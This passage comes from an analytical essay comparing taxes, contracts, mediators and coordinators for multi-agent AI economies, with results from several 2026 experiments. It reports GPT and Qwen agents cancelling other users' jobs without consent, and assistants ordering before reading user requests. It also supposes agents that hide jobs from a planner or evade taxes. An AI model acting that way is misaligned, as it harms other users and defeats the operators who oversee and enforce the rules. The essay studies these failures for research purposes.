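For small deals, that probability is close to zero. B won't sue for 8 if suing costs more than 8, and the median price in Anthropic's market for used belongings was $12. Cheaper automated arbitration could help, as long as owners agree to it in advance and leave a deposit to pay the awards. A court also needs evidence of the breach and has trouble reaching an owner who lives abroad, has no money or can't be identified.

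### Knowing who is behind an agent

Reputation and courts both depend on a link between an agent and the person or company responsible for it. Without that link, an owner can abandon an agent with a bad record or an unpaid debt and start another.

The open agent registries provide little enforcement. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts own 58.5% of the registered agents, so a buyer who compares several agents may be comparing products of one owner. An owner can also sell a registered agent together with its ratings.

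In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. The agency asked for comments by April.

A verified identity helps a court identify whom to pursue and other agents identify whom to avoid, but it doesn't impose a penalty by itself. Proving that the owner authorised a particular deal requires a separate record of what the agent may do. An owner could still put each agent in its own company with no assets, so that anyone who won a lawsuit would collect nothing. Deposits or compulsory insurance would address that problem better than identity checks.

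Requiring every agent to reveal its owner also reduces privacy, and the other side can look up how rich the owner is and raise its price. A certificate could instead confirm that a known, solvent owner is responsible for the agent, with the name revealed only if a court asks for it.

### A tax has to be enforced too

A planner's tax also needs someone to measure the harm, identify the payer and collect the money. An agent often gains more by evading a tax than by breaching a contract. On the server, A could hide its jobs from the planner, or run six jobs without paying.

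| Arrangement | A's payoff if it complies | A's payoff if it cheats | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds the right, B pays 6 in advance | 38 | 42 | 4 |
| Tax of 4 a job | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| B holds the right, A owes 24 for four jobs | 8 | 36 | 28 |

If A is penalized for one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 16 when the contract pays A to hold back, 80 under the tax, and 112 when the victim holds the right. The first arrangement is the easiest to enforce because A has the least to gain by cheating. Bargaining loses this advantage when the victim holds the right. Somebody then has to stop A from using the server without permission, which takes much the same power as collecting a tax.

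A planner is best placed to enforce its rules when it controls access. An operator that runs the server can count the jobs and refuse to start one until A has paid for it, so it needs no court or reputation system. It also enforces one rule for everybody, whereas a thousand contracts may each need a different check. A government that taxes pollution or automation usually can't block the activity until the tax is paid. It relies on sensors or the taxpayer's own records, and has to audit them.

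Fake identities affect some taxes much more than others. A flat charge of 4 per job is hard to avoid by opening new accounts, since each account pays the same rate. The income taxes in *The AI Economist* would be more vulnerable outside a simulation, because where rates rise with income, an owner could split its income among several agents to stay in the lower brackets.

Handing out the revenue may be harder still. The planner in that study divided it equally among the agents. On an open registry like those Xiong and colleagues examined, most of an equal payment would go to placeholders, and owners would register more of them to collect it. The equal starting budgets proposed in *Virtual Agent Economies* would have the same problem. In private bargaining, an owner could also invent victims and demand compensation for each, but a bargainer can refuse to pay until it sees evidence of harm.

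## Experiments that compare the arrangements

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single arrangement, often in a game chosen to suit it. For example, Hua and colleagues used a learned tax to raise welfare in Cleanup, and Christoffersen and colleagues did so with contracts. But the two groups trained different agents in different ways, so their scores don't show which approach works better. A fair comparison needs the same agents on the same task. A few studies from 2026 compare arrangements this way, though none includes both a planner's tax and a negotiated contract.

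### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the Trust Game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense.

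The researchers ran each game first without any of the arrangements and then with each of several. With repetition, the same players meet again after each round with 80% probability and remember the last three rounds. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player can see what its new partner did before. A second version also shows the histories of the partner's earlier partners. With a mediator, a player can let a program choose its action. The program's rule is public and depends on how many players delegate, so it can cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.

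Contracts worked as follows:

1. Each player proposes a contract, which gives one number for each action. If the number is positive, anyone who takes that action receives that many points from the other players. If it is negative, they pay that many.
2. The players vote for every proposal they approve of. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each player decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
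4. They play the game, and the program moves the points.

The players chose their mediator by the same kind of vote. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
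| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediators 0.77. The two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often didn't delegate to the mediator when they should have, and a group of three is more likely to include one of them.

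In the Trust Game, repetition did better than contracts. One reason may be that the contract there must impose a much larger payment to deter defection. A player gains up to 10 by keeping the returns, compared with 1 by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable in 83% of cases, compared with 50–67% for the other models.

Reputation worked badly, and telling players more about the past made it work slightly worse. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. This is another reason to doubt that ratings alone can make agents keep their agreements.

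The theory didn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that another round is likely enough in the repeated games. But there is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects and rejects every contract, so the scores depend on how well the models use each arrangement.

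Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all contribute. With contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than the 1.04 it got with no arrangement. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and the researchers describe the model as sometimes "overly nice".

The program made all payments automatically, so no model could sign a contract and then break it. There were never more than three players, and they knew all the payoffs and made no investments beforehand. These conditions are close to ideal for contracts. The same models would probably score below 0.80 if they had to enforce their own agreements or bargain over private information.

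The study also doesn't show how contracts compare with a tax. Like a planner, the mediator stands outside the game, but it acts only for players that choose to delegate to it, and it doesn't change anyone's payoffs.

### What happens when owners switch models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually moved to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times, each time increasing the share of models with higher payoffs.

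| Arrangement | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement, selection removes the few models that still cooperate. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removes the models that can't use the arrangement properly, and the differences between these three arrangements almost disappear. The test couldn't include reputation because partners change every round.

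This suggests that the choice between these arrangements matters most while weak agents are still common. All six models are now well behind the frontier, so a newer group might start closer to the results after selection. But selection works only if owners notice which agent earns them more, and the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly noticed when they had a weaker agent.

### One coordinator against a team of agents

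Paliskara and colleagues asked a different question, which is how much a group loses when each user has a separate agent. The opening section described their shared token budget, and they ran the same comparison in three other settings:

- In a merge queue, four users each want a bug fix added to shared code before a deadline, but there are too few test machines to check them all in time.
- In a fully booked clinic, 17 to 52 agents each act for one caller. An urgent patient can get a slot only if someone moves a routine appointment, and the run succeeds only if the displaced patient gets a new one.
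- In a personal-assistant setting, 4 to 16 users share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The coordinator doesn't tax anyone because it decides for all the users, so there are no separate agents whose behaviour a tax could change. The teams could exchange messages but couldn't sign binding contracts. The results therefore compare central control with communication between teams, not a planner's incentives with bargaining. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

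| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team that can talk | Team with the best added help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | Beats the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | Both patients get suitable bookings | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Personal assistants | The special request is honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate | Tested only on failed runs |

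The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as token-budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. In the merge queue, teams rarely put the most valuable fixes first.

In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When callers gave their information in pieces, at least one agent had all the relevant facts for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 failed to book on time. Direct messages didn't always help. An Opus 5 team that shared the clinic's calendar and patient notes but couldn't exchange direct messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for one that could.

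The personal assistants often placed an order before reading their messages. In the runs that ended in an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the special request at least 94% of the time, but had read it before ordering only 47–67% of the time.

In the token-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, perhaps because more valuable jobs replaced low-value ones. But an agent that can cancel another user's job for free has no reason to pay that user to give it up, so bargaining in this setting would first need a rule about who may cancel which jobs.

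### When teams beat the coordinator

A few simple additions helped the teams do better than the coordinator. For the token budget, the researchers added a team lead that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With 4 or 8 users, the team then beat the coordinator, even when the lead could only give advice. With 16 users, the team with a lead still did better than a team without one.

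In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when the researchers told them the release manager's order of priority.

The clinic teams improved most when every agent received three instructions: insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. With a coordinator instead, Sonnet 5 teams reached 74.2%.

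The best fix for the personal assistants was to have the platform block the order until the agent had read its messages. When failed Opus 5 runs were rerun with this block, they honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes. Letting only a lead place the order barely changed the 46% rate.

These improvements show that an outsider can sometimes recover most of the loss without payments, by setting priorities or a procedure. A price on tokens, by contrast, would not make an agent read its messages. The improvements don't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues report the additions only for teams, and a coordinator with the same instructions might improve too.

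### Rules that agents write and rules from outside

The study that comes closest to testing planners against self-government compares rules instead of payments. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) placed groups of six agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, under one of two kinds of written rules. Some groups proposed their own rules every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. Others had to follow rules that an automated search had found beforehand by trying many versions in simulation.

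In the main game, each agent receives 10 tokens a round and can put some into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the agents share it equally. An agent can also spend a token to take 3 from another agent. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the poorest agent.

The researchers then changed the pool's multiplier but kept the imposed rules the same. Their score adds points for productivity and survival and subtracts points for harm such as free riding, so it isn't a measure of welfare.

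| Each token in the pool becomes | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules imposed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tokens | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 token | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 tokens | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The imposed rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who didn't. This worked well when contributions grew. When the pool began to shrink, the same rules forced the agents to waste their tokens, and they did worse than with no rules. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adjusted.

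In 30 runs across three games, no group voted for a rule that made agents pay to punish free riders. The groups preferred minimum contributions and general appeals to fairness, although their rules included a 5% penalty for giving too little. Niranjani and colleagues think agents are reluctant to create sanctions against themselves. The difference might also arise because the search could test many rules before the game started.

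In a third game, agents traded goods without knowing how much others valued them, and neither kind of rule made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that good deals in this game depend on judging each case separately.

The drop at 0.75 is a problem with fixed rules, and a planner that can observe the multiplier could update them. The self-written rules aren't contracts, since a majority can bind the rest. The study does show that a planner's advantage can depend on conditions staying as they were when it chose its policy.

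### Can a tax copy side payments?

*Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2016) shows that a tax can always lead to the same behaviour as a given set of side payments. The paper studies agents that each have a goal they won't give up for any payoff. Such an agent considers costs only when choosing between outcomes that both achieve its goal or both miss it.

In Turrini's main example, two robots called Ann and Bob can lift and move a heavy block only if they work together. Ann wants the block moved, which takes 8 units of its energy. Bob only wants to try lifting the block, which takes 10 units of its energy, and helping to move the block would take another 10. Bob therefore won't help with the move. Ann expects this, so it doesn't even try to lift the block.

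Ann can solve the problem by promising Bob, say, 11 units for helping move the block. A planner can get the same result by charging Bob 11 units for not helping.

| | Block moved? | Ann spends | Bob spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or tax | No | 0 | 10 |
| Ann pays Bob 11 for helping | Yes | 19 | 9 |
| Planner charges Bob 11 for not helping | Yes | 8 | 20 |

The same idea works in general because shifting all of an agent's payoffs by the same amount doesn't change which outcome it prefers. A planner can replace a payment for one outcome with an equal charge on all the others.

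The result covers only which outcomes are Nash equilibria once the payments are fixed. As Turrini points out, it doesn't show whether the agents would choose those payments. Ann would rather pay 10.5 than 11, and Jackson and Wilkie showed that such choices can prevent an efficient deal. The result also doesn't account for who pays. Bob would accept Ann's offer but reject the planner's charge. The planner also has to know that 11 is enough.

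The reverse requires outside funding. Turrini adds an agent that has unlimited funds, can pay everyone else and never receives anything. If suitable payments could make an outcome every agent's best choice, and a tax could sustain that outcome, this agent's payments can sustain it too. The added agent is in effect a planner that uses only subsidies, which someone has to fund.

Turrini also shows that taxes can support bargaining. Sometimes agents could agree on an outcome in principle but don't have enough money to keep one another from deviating. A planner can then tax all the other outcomes until each agent does at least as well from the agreed outcome as it could by making its own offers.

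### What a direct test would need

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to compare a planner's tax with contracts negotiated by the same AI agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of shared resources added sanctions, reputation or contracts, but that the experimenters chose the institution or limited the choice.

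Cleanup would be a good place to start, since both approaches have already worked there. The training method of Christoffersen and colleagues first teaches agents to play under randomly chosen payments. To an agent that cleans the river, a payment has the same effect whether it comes from a planner or a contract. Researchers could therefore train one set of agents and use them in every condition:

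1. The agents receive no payments.
2. A planner sets the payment for cleaning and charges the other agents for it.
3. The agents propose, accept or reject a contract with the same kinds of payment.
4. The planner sets its payments first, and the agents can then sign contracts on top.
5. A single learner controls all the agents, as in the joint training that Christoffersen and colleagues used for comparison.

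The second and third conditions would differ only in who chooses the payment and whether the agents can refuse. The fourth would test whether agents bargain past the optimum after a tax. The fifth would show how much welfare is achievable, as the coordinator does in the token-budget study.

The result would depend heavily on what each party knows. Suppose each of A's jobs on the shared server reduces B's payoff by either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A may run as many jobs as it likes, and everyone knows A's gains. The planner knows only that the harm averages 4, so it charges A 4 per job and returns the revenue in fixed amounts.

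| Arrangement | Welfare if the harm is 2 | Welfare if the harm is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Tax of 4 a job | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| A makes a single offer to B | 24 | 9 | 16.5 |
| B makes a single offer to A | 25 | 9 | 17 |

When A makes the offer, it does best by asking for almost 18 in return for cutting back to three jobs. B accepts only if the harm is 6, so they miss a small gain when the harm is 2. When B makes the offer, it has all the information it needs, and they always reach the best outcome. A planner that could measure the harm from the server's logs would also reach 17. Letting only one side see the harm would partly determine which arrangement does best in an experiment, so researchers should test several versions.

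Bargaining with A's offer beats the tax by only 0.5, so experimenters also have to subtract the cost of messages, computing and measurement. The test would need many repetitions too. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times, which was enough to separate averages of 0.07 and 0.80 but wouldn't reliably detect a difference this small.

Researchers could then change one condition at a time, such as increasing the number of agents from 2 to 50 or requiring an agent to invest before the payment is settled. If agents can breach a contract, they should also be able to evade the tax, with the same chance of being caught. The harm should sometimes be unpredictable, because Sajja and Zimmermann found that contracts became unreliable under uncertainty. The agents should also sometimes be unequal, because Wyse and colleagues found that agents did poorly in lopsided games. If conditions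 change midway, the planner should get as many chances to revise its tax as the agents get to renegotiate.

Experiments with language models would need to control the wording as carefully as the payments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents sharing a fishery voted on whether to remove one of their members. The same proposal passed 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred. If the planner's charge were called a "tax" and the same payment in a contract a "reward", the experiment might measure the models' reactions to those words.
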